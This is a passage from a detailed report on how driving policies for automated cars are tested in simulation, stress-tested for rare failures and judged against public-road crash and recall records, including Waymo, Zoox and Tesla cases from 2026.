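With a margin of 5 metres, a κ of 0.1 and ten steps a second, a car 20 metres from another may approach it at up to 9.6 metres a second. At 10 metres, the limit falls to 3.8 metres a second. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's output from those that satisfy the condition.

The table compares this filter with the two training methods. A violation is a run that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule. The last column shows results for a left turn in denser traffic than was usual in training.

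| System | Reached destination | Froze | Violations | Violations, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| Constrained training | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 23.1% |
| Risk-sensitive training, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Risk-sensitive training, adaptive filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

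With the fixed filter, the car hardly ever crossed the intersection, and it still had violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no command within the car's physical limits satisfies the condition. Their adaptive filter prevented most of the freezing by loosening the condition when the policy was confident and tightening it when uncertainty was unusually high. But in dense traffic, it had more than twice as many violations as the fixed filter. All the policies received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so the comparison did not test conflicting sensor inputs.

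The adaptive filter loses some of the independence from the policy that makes a filter valuable, because it estimates uncertainty partly from how far the policy's five critics disagree. Like any ensemble, the critics may all agree about a frozen camera's picture, and the filter would then loosen its condition when the car most needs it. A developer could reduce this risk by also basing the adjustment on a separate sensor check and by setting a minimum distance that applies however low the estimated uncertainty is.

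## Testing in simulation and searching for rare failures

Road tests with a few cars are unlikely to reveal a failure as rare as the one in Cruise's San Francisco crash. A simulator can stage the same situation thousands of times a day without endangering anyone. Whether it can reproduce a sensor conflict depends on the data it gives the policy.

### Object lists and simulated sensors

Many simulators, including GigaFlow, give the policy a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The simulator copies this list from its own record of the scene, so the list is correct unless developers deliberately change it. It also contains no separate camera and lidar readings that could contradict each other. To expose the policy to mistakes, developers have to add an error model, a program that deletes objects from the list, adds false ones and shifts the positions of others. The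 policy then encounters only the kinds of error the developers thought of, at the rates they chose.

Other simulators calculate what each sensor would record, such as the pixels of an image or the points of a lidar scan. If such a simulator models how steam affects laser light and radio waves, its lidar and radar readings of a steam cloud will conflict without anyone scripting it. But if its fog whitens the camera image and leaves the lidar data unchanged, a policy trained in it will learn that lidar is always reliable in fog.

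Detailed sensor models are also slow. Reinforcement learning needs them to run faster than real time, but they rarely do, according to Turlej's (2023) doctoral thesis at AGH University of Krakow, *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*. At real-time speed, one computer would need more than a year to simulate 10,000 hours of practice.

### Game engines, reconstructed streets and world models

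The CARLA simulator, used in several experiments described earlier, runs on a video-game engine. Its virtual sensors all observe the same three-dimensional model of a street, so their readings are aligned in space and time, and the simulator has the true position of every object. An experimenter can whiten one camera's image or repeat its old frames while the other sensors keep working, as in the tests of surprise-based sensor selection.

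Producing realistic sensor readings is harder. Game engines usually draw scenes by rasterisation, which is fast but handles complex lighting poorly. Ray tracing is slower but follows light as it bounces between surfaces, which matters when simulating low sun on a wet road. Radar models need similar calculations to reproduce the false echoes that occur when a wave bounces off more than one surface.

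*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulators built on game engines fail to produce realistic sensor data. Turlej's thesis suggests a practical standard for cameras: a detector trained on real images should perform about as well on simulated ones. That comparison measures realism for one detector and one sensor. Testing sensor conflict also requires the camera and lidar to fail together as often in the simulator as on the road.

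Gao and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science & Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, reconstructed real streets from recorded drives instead of drawing them. They selected risky clips in dense traffic and fitted a separate model to each with a method called 3D Gaussian splatting. The method represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the images calculated from them match the recorded ones. The software can then calculate what the cameras would have recorded from a slightly different position.

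The policy first learned by imitation and then alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation. Each action covered half a second, after which the simulator moved the car and calculated new camera images. The policy lost reward for hitting something or straying too far from the human driver's recorded position or heading. Any of these also ended the episode, because the simulated images typically become noisy afterwards.

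In reconstructed scenes it had not trained on, the policy collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation. This is good evidence that the reward helped, but training and testing used the same kind of reconstruction, so the result does not measure how realistic the images are. Developers can check the images by holding back some recorded frames and comparing them with the calculated ones. This check covers only positions the recording car passed through, but a policy that swerves to avoid a crash needs images from other positions.

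*RAD* is also poorly suited to studying sensor conflict. Its policy receives camera images but no lidar or radar data. The other road users replay their recorded movements, so they do not react when the car brakes. Reinforcement learning does not update the parts of the network that detect vehicles and lane markings, so those parts cannot learn from a crash to interpret a washed-out image better, although a separate image-processing part can still change.

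In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that generates sensor data with a learned world model. According to Waymo (2026), the company further trained Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can specify how the car drives, rearrange the road and its traffic, or describe the weather, time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company says the model's output stays realistic when the car takes a new route, where a reconstructed scene would become unrealistic for lack of recorded images.

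The announcement does not mention radar data, so it provides no evidence that the model can reproduce a disagreement between lidar and radar over steam. The model generates camera and lidar data jointly, which keeps them consistent. This is useful in ordinary scenes, but a network trained mainly on moments when the sensors agreed may also generate agreement where real sensors would differ. Genie 3 learned about tornadoes from video, which contains no lidar data, so the simulated lidar returns from flying debris are probably an extrapolation.

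A feature that converts dashcam videos into simulations has a similar weakness, although Waymo says it gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation comes from actual footage. If a pedestrian at night is too dark to show up in the video, the model has no evidence for adding her to the lidar data. Both simulated sensors would then show an empty road, whereas a real lidar might have detected her, giving the car conflicting inputs and a chance to brake.

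Outsiders have little evidence about the model's realism. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo says that internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date. Waabi, another developer of self-driving software, reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its own simulator, based on a paired test that compares how a vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. This test is sensible because it measures what the vehicle does. But if the score is an average over situations, the simulator could be completely unrealistic in three situations out of a thousand and still score 99.7 per cent, and the sensor conflicts that matter may be rarer than that.

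### Training with simulated perception errors

Turlej used object lists with an error model to test which kinds of error a policy should encounter in training. He trained three driving policies with the same network design, reward and training method on simulated motorways, varying only the quality of the object lists and lane markings.

One policy trained with exact information. Another trained with momentary errors, which were independent from one step to the next. Positions and speeds had random noise, a vehicle could disappear for a single step, and a ghost vehicle could appear for a single step. The remaining policy trained with lasting errors. Newly visible vehicles took time to appear on the list, a vehicle that dropped off it stayed missing for about a second and a half or longer, and ghosts persisted and moved along the road. Errors in position and speed drifted according to a rule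 that can be simplified as

$$e_{t+\Delta t}=(1-\lambda\,\Delta t)\,e_t+\text{noise}$$

Here e is the error, Δt is the time between updates and λ sets how quickly an old error fades. With λ at 0.5 per second, one of the values in the thesis, an error halves in about 1.4 seconds. Real perception errors also tend to last, because their causes persist and tracking software smooths its estimates over time.

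Turlej then ran each policy for 100 drives of up to 50 seconds in each of the three conditions. The table gives the share of drives that failed.

| Errors in training | Tested without errors | Tested with momentary errors | Tested with lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| Momentary | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Lasting | 3% | 2% | 3% |

A developer who tested only with exact information would have had no reason to prefer any of the three policies. With lasting errors, the policy trained without errors steered violently in response to ghosts and late detections, and it most often crashed into the road barrier. It sometimes survived a momentary error because the error ended before the car had swerved far. Training with momentary errors helped considerably but did not prepare a policy for a ghost that stayed in place.

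The settings in the thesis suggest that the two kinds of error differed in how many ghost vehicles were present, as well as in how long they lasted. The lasting-error condition averaged about 0.4 to 0.8 ghost vehicles at any moment, depending on how often the error model updated, compared with about 0.06 in the momentary-error condition. The number of ghosts may therefore explain some of the difference in failures. An experiment that kept the total time with ghosts equal would separate the two effects.

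Even the best policy was far from fit for the road. In the lasting-error condition, it failed in 3 of 100 drives that averaged about 46 seconds, or roughly once every 25 minutes of driving. The average length also implies that at least nine of the 100 drives ended before their time limit, so some drives ended early without being counted as failures.

Because all three conditions ran in the same traffic simulator, Turlej added six scripted tests with deliberately difficult errors, some of which may have made a collision unavoidable. The policy trained with lasting errors had the fewest collisions in every test, though it still crashed in between 4 and 31 per cent of runs. In several tests, training with momentary errors produced worse results than training with no errors.

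In one scripted test, the list of vehicles showed the car ahead travelling 20 metres a second faster than it really was, but gave its correct position. A policy with memory could have noticed that the gap was shrinking much faster than the reported speed allowed. Turlej's policies received only the current list, so they could not make that comparison.

The thesis models the output of a perception system after it has combined its sensors. A ghost in the list could result from a conflict that the fusion software resolved wrongly, but the policy never receives the two contradictory readings. The experiment therefore supports training with lasting errors, but does not show whether a policy can learn to judge which of two sensors to trust. Turlej also calls for tests in real conditions, since all the results come from simulation.

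### Searching for failures

Random testing samples situations at their assumed real-world rates and records what goes wrong. This simple method gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate if the assumed rates are right, but nearly all the drives are uneventful. If a policy crashes twice in 10 million drives, a random sample of 10,000 drives has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a crash. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is no higher than two in 10 million would take about 15 million drives without a crash.

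Adaptive stress testing replaces chance with a search for the most probable way to make the system fail. Engineers first developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A search program, often itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances x at each step, such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a lidar reading. It looks for the sequence that solves

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t)\quad\text{among sequences that end in a crash}$$

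where p is the probability of each disturbance, given what has already happened. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a car crashes after ten successive lidar errors, each with a probability of one third, and also after a single camera freeze with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The ten errors have a combined probability of about 1 in 59,000, so the search would rank the camera freeze as the more likely cause. The ranking depends entirely on the probabilities that the engineers supply.

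Turlej's thesis includes a search that can change other vehicles' movements and the policy's perception of them at the same time. The search rewards scenarios in which the vehicles come close together or collide, and it penalises large perception errors, so it favours small errors that cause crashes. It also penalises similarity to scenarios already found, to avoid returning the same crash repeatedly. Because the policy's reactions make the problem irregular, the search uses a particle swarm, a group of trial solutions that move towards the best ones found so far.

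In one of the resulting scenarios, the policy's car was joining a main road while another vehicle braked in the nearest lane. The search gave that vehicle's sideways position an error that drifted from about 1.5 metres on one side to 1 metre on the other. The drift made the vehicle appear to be changing lanes, and the policy's car moved into the nearest lane and hit it. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such a drift, but a badly adjusted tracking filter might.

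The policy in these searches had trained without perception errors, so the results do not show how hard it is to find failures in the policy trained with lasting errors. Some scenarios also contained manoeuvres that looked like deliberate attempts to cause an accident. Turlej suggests penalising implausible movements and concentrating on crashes that would be the tested car's responsibility. That would make the results more useful, but too strict a definition of plausible could exclude the unusual events the search is meant to find.

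Adversarial training uses such scenarios to improve the policy as well as to test it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a March paper, alternates between training an attacker, which controls the paths of other road users, and training the driving policy against it. The attacker proposes several paths for the same scene. The software estimates the return Ĵ that the driving policy would earn against each path, by comparing the path with the policy's recent drives, and selects path k with probability

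$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours damaging paths. If three paths would leave the policy with returns of 10, 8 and 2, the most damaging path, with a return of 2, has a 94 per cent chance of being selected at a temperature of 2 and a 50 per cent chance at a temperature of 10. The higher temperature therefore gives the policy more varied practice.

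The attacker then learns from pairs of paths in which the more damaging one is marked as preferable, while a penalty discourages it from departing too far from natural traffic. As the policy improves and old attacks stop working, the preferred paths change too. Because the attacker tries to lower the policy's total return, it can find failures, such as leaving the road, that a search for collisions would miss. The paper reports that policies trained this way cope much better with dangerous situations they did not encounter in training.

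This attacker changes sensor readings only by changing traffic. Developers could extend the method with an attacker that freezes a camera or adds false lidar returns. They would need a model of which faults are natural, and recorded traffic does not supply one. Without that model to restrict it, the attacker could blind every sensor at once, and the policy would probably learn never to move.

### From a test result to a crash rate

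A search that concentrates on dangerous situations makes crashes more common in testing than on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test result by how often the situation occurs on the road divided by how often it occurs in the test.

Take a sensor conflict that occurs once in a million real drives, and a test programme that stages it once in a hundred. In 10,000 test drives the conflict occurs 100 times and causes 20 crashes. With p for its frequency on the road, q for its frequency in the test, k for the number of crashes and n for the number of test drives, the estimated rate of such crashes is

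$$\frac{p}{q}\times\frac{k}{n}=\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-2}}\times\frac{20}{10{,}000}=2\times10^{-7}$$

or 2 crashes in 10 million real drives. Observing 20 such crashes without staging the conflict would take about 100 million drives, so the method has reduced the number of drives by a factor of 10,000. With 20 crashes, chance alone leaves a 95 per cent range of about 1.2 to 3.1 crashes in 10 million drives.

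The assumed frequency can cause a much larger error. If the conflict occurs once in 100,000 drives, the assumed frequency and the resulting crash estimate are both ten times too low, and the true rate would be 20 crashes in 10 million drives. More test drives would only narrow the statistical range around the wrong estimate.

Nobody outside the companies has good figures for how often sensor conflicts occur, and the companies may not have them either. A million drives without a particular conflict would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per million drives. The logs are also incomplete, because a fusion network can resolve a conflict without recording it, and a failure that all the sensors share may not appear in the logs at all.

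The mix of staged conflicts must also resemble the real mix. If a policy crashes in 38 per cent of encounters with thick steam and 2 per cent of encounters with thin steam, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 20 per cent. If nine out of ten real encounters are with thin steam, the correct rate is 5.6 per cent. Developers therefore need to know how often each important variant occurs, as well as how often steam occurs in general.

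Shuo Feng and colleagues applied these ideas to traffic in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would be most informative, and used importance sampling to recover the natural crash rate. They called the method dense because it removes uneventful moments, which add mainly noise to the training signal, from the training data and connects the critical ones. They tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on test tracks, and claimed that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

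A speed-up of that size is plausible, since the example above achieves a factor of 10,000 with a much simpler method. It was shown for dangers from other vehicles, whose natural behaviour researchers can measure from large collections of recorded traffic. Using the same procedure for sensor conflicts would require comparable data on faults. Later research has also tried to use rare events to improve driving policies, not just to test them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* cites Feng and colleagues' work among methods for finding rare events faster, and criticises such methods because they often stop at testing without improving the policy.

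### The gap between simulator and road

A policy can learn to exploit regularities that exist only in its simulator. In Turlej's error model, ghost vehicles usually appear about 45 metres ahead, near the centre of the car's own lane, and keep a constant acceleration. A policy trained with them could learn to discount any vehicle that fits this description. This would raise its score in the simulator, but it could cause a fatal crash if the sensors detected a real vehicle late. Nothing in the thesis indicates that Turlej's policy learned to do this.

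Developers often respond with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's lighting, textures, friction and sensor noise in the hope that the real world falls within the range. The Tartu team's policies, for example, began to work in CARLA only after training with varied steering and acceleration. But the variation has to include the kinds of difference the policy will meet. Turlej's momentary errors, a form of domain randomisation, did not prepare the policy for lasting ones.

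Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in does not reveal failures caused by sensor effects the simulator omits. If the simulator leaves out lidar returns from steam, the policy gets no practice with them and can pass the test without encountering them. Adding new streets and traffic does not help if the same software generates the sensor data. A second simulator from a different developer is a better test, though both teams may have overlooked the same effect.

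Recorded sensor data allows a check that does not depend on simulated errors. Turlej describes a test that runs the policy twice on the same recorded moments, once with the real perception output and once with a description corrected by hand. If the car would brake with the corrected description but not with the perception output, the perception error was dangerous. The test cannot show what would have happened next, because the recording does not react to the policy. Turlej could not run the test on his own policies because no open data set paired radar-based object lists with the objects' true positions.

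Some sensor conflicts also come from the vehicle's electronics, for example when a camera frame arrives late. A simulator that runs only the policy's software may never produce these conflicts. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the actual electronic unit to the simulator, so delays in the unit affect the result.

### Waymo's Critic

Waymo uses the Critic, the model that also evaluates its driving system during reinforcement learning, to look for undesirable driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo says that without it the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic evaluates the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week and tens of billions in simulation. It assesses safety, compliance with traffic laws and comfort, while engineers handle the most complex cases.

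In Waymo's 2025 account, the Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. The revised driving system then drives in the simulator, where the Critic verifies that the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety framework confirms that there is no unreasonable risk. Starting from real trips is a strength because they include situations that nobody thought to simulate.

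The Critic is not fully independent of the driving system and the simulator, because Waymo derives all three from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each task. An error in that model could appear in all three. If the model has learned to treat a certain lidar pattern as harmless spray, the driving system may drive through it, the simulator may never place a solid object behind it, and the Critic may approve the result. Separate training for each task should reduce these shared errors, but Waymo publishes no figures on how often all three are wrong at once.

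If the Critic fails to detect a particular kind of late braking, reinforcement learning provides no signal to correct it, and a check by the same Critic will not find it. A separate evaluator not used in training would be more likely to catch it. On the road, a near miss with a pedestrian is also hard for the Critic to identify if no sensor detected the pedestrian, because the records look like those of a normal drive.

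Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, called the use of simulated data both to build and to validate world models "the ultimate in hubris" and predicted that it would lead to deaths. Waymo responded by citing its cars' safety record. That record is evidence of how the whole system performs in conditions the cars have met, but not of whether the simulator reproduces sensor conflicts they have rarely or never encountered.

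Developers could answer Koopman's question for at least some sensor conflicts by driving a car through steam, spray and low sun on a closed track, with a dummy pedestrian in some of the runs, and recording every sensor's readings. They would give the simulator only the conditions and the positions of the objects, then compare its predicted readings with the recorded ones. The comparison should include how often two sensors miss the dummy at the same moment, because a simulator can reproduce each sensor's error rate correctly and still get that number badly wrong.

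## What driving on public roads has and has not shown

Public roads contain every sensor effect that a simulator leaves out, so real driving is the most direct evidence of how a system behaves. How much it can prove depends on the mileage. If fatal crashes happen at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a clean record one time in twenty is given by

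$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a particular event does not occur in a million miles of driving, its rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than 3 per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued that developers could not prove automated cars safe by test driving alone. To support this, they calculated how far the cars would have to drive for a comparison with each of three US road figures from 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

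| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| An improvement of 20% on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

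Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now reports more than 200 million miles without a driver. This exceeds every mileage requirement in the table for injuries and crashes, but none of those for deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 200 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that the human rate changes over time, and that it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

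The time estimates are more out of date than the mileages. They were based on 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars, and a fleet of that size would need a little over three months at the same pace. It would still need more than 11 years to cover 11 billion miles.

### How few miles fall in rare conditions

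If a certain sensor conflict occurs in one mile out of every 100,000, then 200 million miles of driving include only 2,000 miles with that conflict. Driving all 2,000 without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/2,000, or 1.5 per 1,000 miles. That is about 370 times the average for human drivers in Waymo's cities, who have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. Lowering the bound to the human average would take about 740,000 miles with the conflict, and therefore 74 billion miles of ordinary driving. The average is a strict standard, because people crash more than usual in fog or smoke, but adjusting for that would not raise it 370-fold.

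The failures would hardly affect the overall record either. A car that crashed 1.5 times per 1,000 miles during the conflict, and never otherwise, would have 0.015 crashes per million miles in total, about 1 per cent of the crash rate researchers have measured for Waymo.

The calculation also needs the number of miles driven in the condition. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and year, which is more than its competitors do, but it doesn't break the figures down by weather, light, or how well the sensors agreed. If the company keeps its cars away from storms, its total will include fewer stormy miles than the same number of miles driven by people.

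### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers' main difficulty was that companies and people report different incidents. During the study period, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of the car when entering a car park. People, by contrast, report about half of all crashes. The researchers reduced 1,692 company records to 977 separate incidents and removed those that occurred off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged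 whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The rates in the table are crash involvements per million miles, and the last column gives the 95 per cent range for the difference.

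| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 60% to 75% lower |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 68% to 89% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 97% lower to 69% higher |
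| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall reduction of 68 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The study included too few crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, one and three respectively, to draw a conclusion about either group.

If Waymo's cars often braked hard in traffic for obstacles that weren't there, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. The figure for being hit from behind shows no sign of this. However, a sudden stop can hurt somebody without causing a crash. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch found that Waymo's and Zoox's cars injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. Abrupt braking was the most common cause, and the cars often braked for debris that did not exist.

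The result depends on how the researchers sorted the crashes, but it would hold even if they had sorted many of them wrongly. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes that remained after the first exclusions, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. They left out 308 of those crashes, and would have to have been wrong about 139 of them for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16 per cent of the discarded crashes. Adding back that share of Waymo's discarded crashes would still leave its rate about 44 per cent below the human rate.

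The comparison groups do not match exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. In San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower, its cars drove mostly in the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how well a careful person can drive. 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the car drives.

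The study provides very little evidence about rare conditions. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and nobody can calculate a wet-road crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove on them. The study also left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

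### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers published a study of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It found that the company's cars had 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found a crash rate 55 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

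To account for unreported crashes, these studies either add an estimate of them to the human total or compare only severe events that seldom go unreported, such as those in which an airbag inflates. The first method assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that companies must disclose. The second avoids that assumption but leaves fewer crashes to count. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar results, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

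The studies are less independent than they look, because they cover largely the same driving. IIHS also took its mileage from Waymo's 2025 paper, so an error in that figure would distort both results in the same direction.

A larger data set fills one of the gaps that IIHS left. In March 2026 Waymo reported 62 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark, a reduction of 92 per cent. This implies about 5 such crashes where human drivers would have had 67. For cyclists, the reduction was 85 per cent, or about 7 injury crashes instead of 46. These are the company's own figures, but differences this large would be hard to produce by the choice of benchmark alone.

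### What the recalls revealed

Over the same period, driving on public roads exposed failures that testing had not prevented. When US manufacturers recall vehicles for a safety defect, they must describe the defect to NHTSA. Three such filings from 2026 involve conditions that a driving policy rarely encounters.

On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it into a creek (Ferrell, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

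The sensors had supplied the warning, so the failure was mainly in the software's decision-making. Its estimate of the danger was uncertain, and it did not treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop. Two months earlier, Waymo had used a flooded cul-de-sac to advertise its new simulator, but being able to simulate a flood evidently does not guarantee that the car will respond to one correctly.

The second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and describes two groups of events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars wrongly prioritising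 the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording does not establish whether the cars misread the cones or recognised them and drove through anyway.

On 20 June an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". NHTSA (2026) described the defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the smoke.

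The Zoox case therefore falls under sensing, if sensing includes interpreting the readings. Neither document gives the lidar, radar or camera readings. The sensors may have given conflicting readings of the smoke, or they may all have recorded it clearly while the software had no category for it.

Another Waymo recall, from November, involved the software's memory. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a crash in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when they had passed, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain a command once the person giving it was out of sight, which is a problem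 of partial observability.

| Event | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Waymo in floodwater | Judgement: the car detected the water and continued |
| Waymo at closed ramps, Phoenix | Sensing: the car did not recognise the signs |
| Waymo in closed lanes, Bay Area | Sensing or judgement: the filing does not separate them |
| Zoox in smoke | Sensing, though the readings are not public |
| Waymo and the hidden officer | Memory: the car lost a command it had understood |

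The companies left the space for the cause blank in their filings on floods, freeway lanes and smoke. Nothing in those filings connects the failures to reinforcement learning.

Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events happened on another. A crash rate doesn't show this clustering. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others may repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes. Clustering also weakens the 3/n rule, which assumes independent events. A thousand trips without incident past the same well-marked closure are little evidence that the cars can handle a closure with a different layout.

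### After a software update

A developer normally answers such a failure with new software, and the new version starts with no driving record. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets an update every five weeks, each version accumulates 20 million miles. With no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 15 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.5 if all 200 million miles counted. For the sensor conflict that occurs in one mile out of 100,000, each version has driven only 200 miles, and the limit rises to 1.5 failures per 100 miles.

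The relevance of miles driven on an earlier software version depends on what has changed since. If engineers edit one hand-written rule, they can list the situations where it applies and keep most of their earlier evidence for the rest. But retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs the old version handled well.

Ordinary crashes are common enough that a serious deterioration would become visible within weeks. In 20 million miles, a fleet would have about 80 police-reported crashes at the human rate and about 26 at Waymo's. The long record also supports some trust in Waymo's process. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that the crash rate of Google's cars was 64 per cent below the human rate, and after years of updates the latest figure is 68 per cent below.

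The record is worse for rare failures. Every driverless Waymo had the construction-zone remedy by 29 June. Eight cars again failed to identify closed freeway lanes correctly between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, but three more entered a coned-off work area on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway service across the US. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June remedy may still have reduced the rate of such mistakes, but checking this requires knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it.

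In another example, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas. Austin's school district counted at least five violations after Waymo had told it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

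Some remedies restrict the service instead of changing how the car drives. After the flood, Waymo first kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. This protects people immediately, but the cars then gather almost no evidence of how a later version handles water.

### Tesla's claim for version 15

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD (Supervised), which it advertised as having "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, Tesla attributes a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos.

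The company has not defined a critical intervention or said which version or test the comparison is based on. Phil Duan, who helps lead its self-driving work, wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 "across the fleet". But the first customers were just receiving version 15 when he wrote this, so the figure is very unlikely to be based on their driving.

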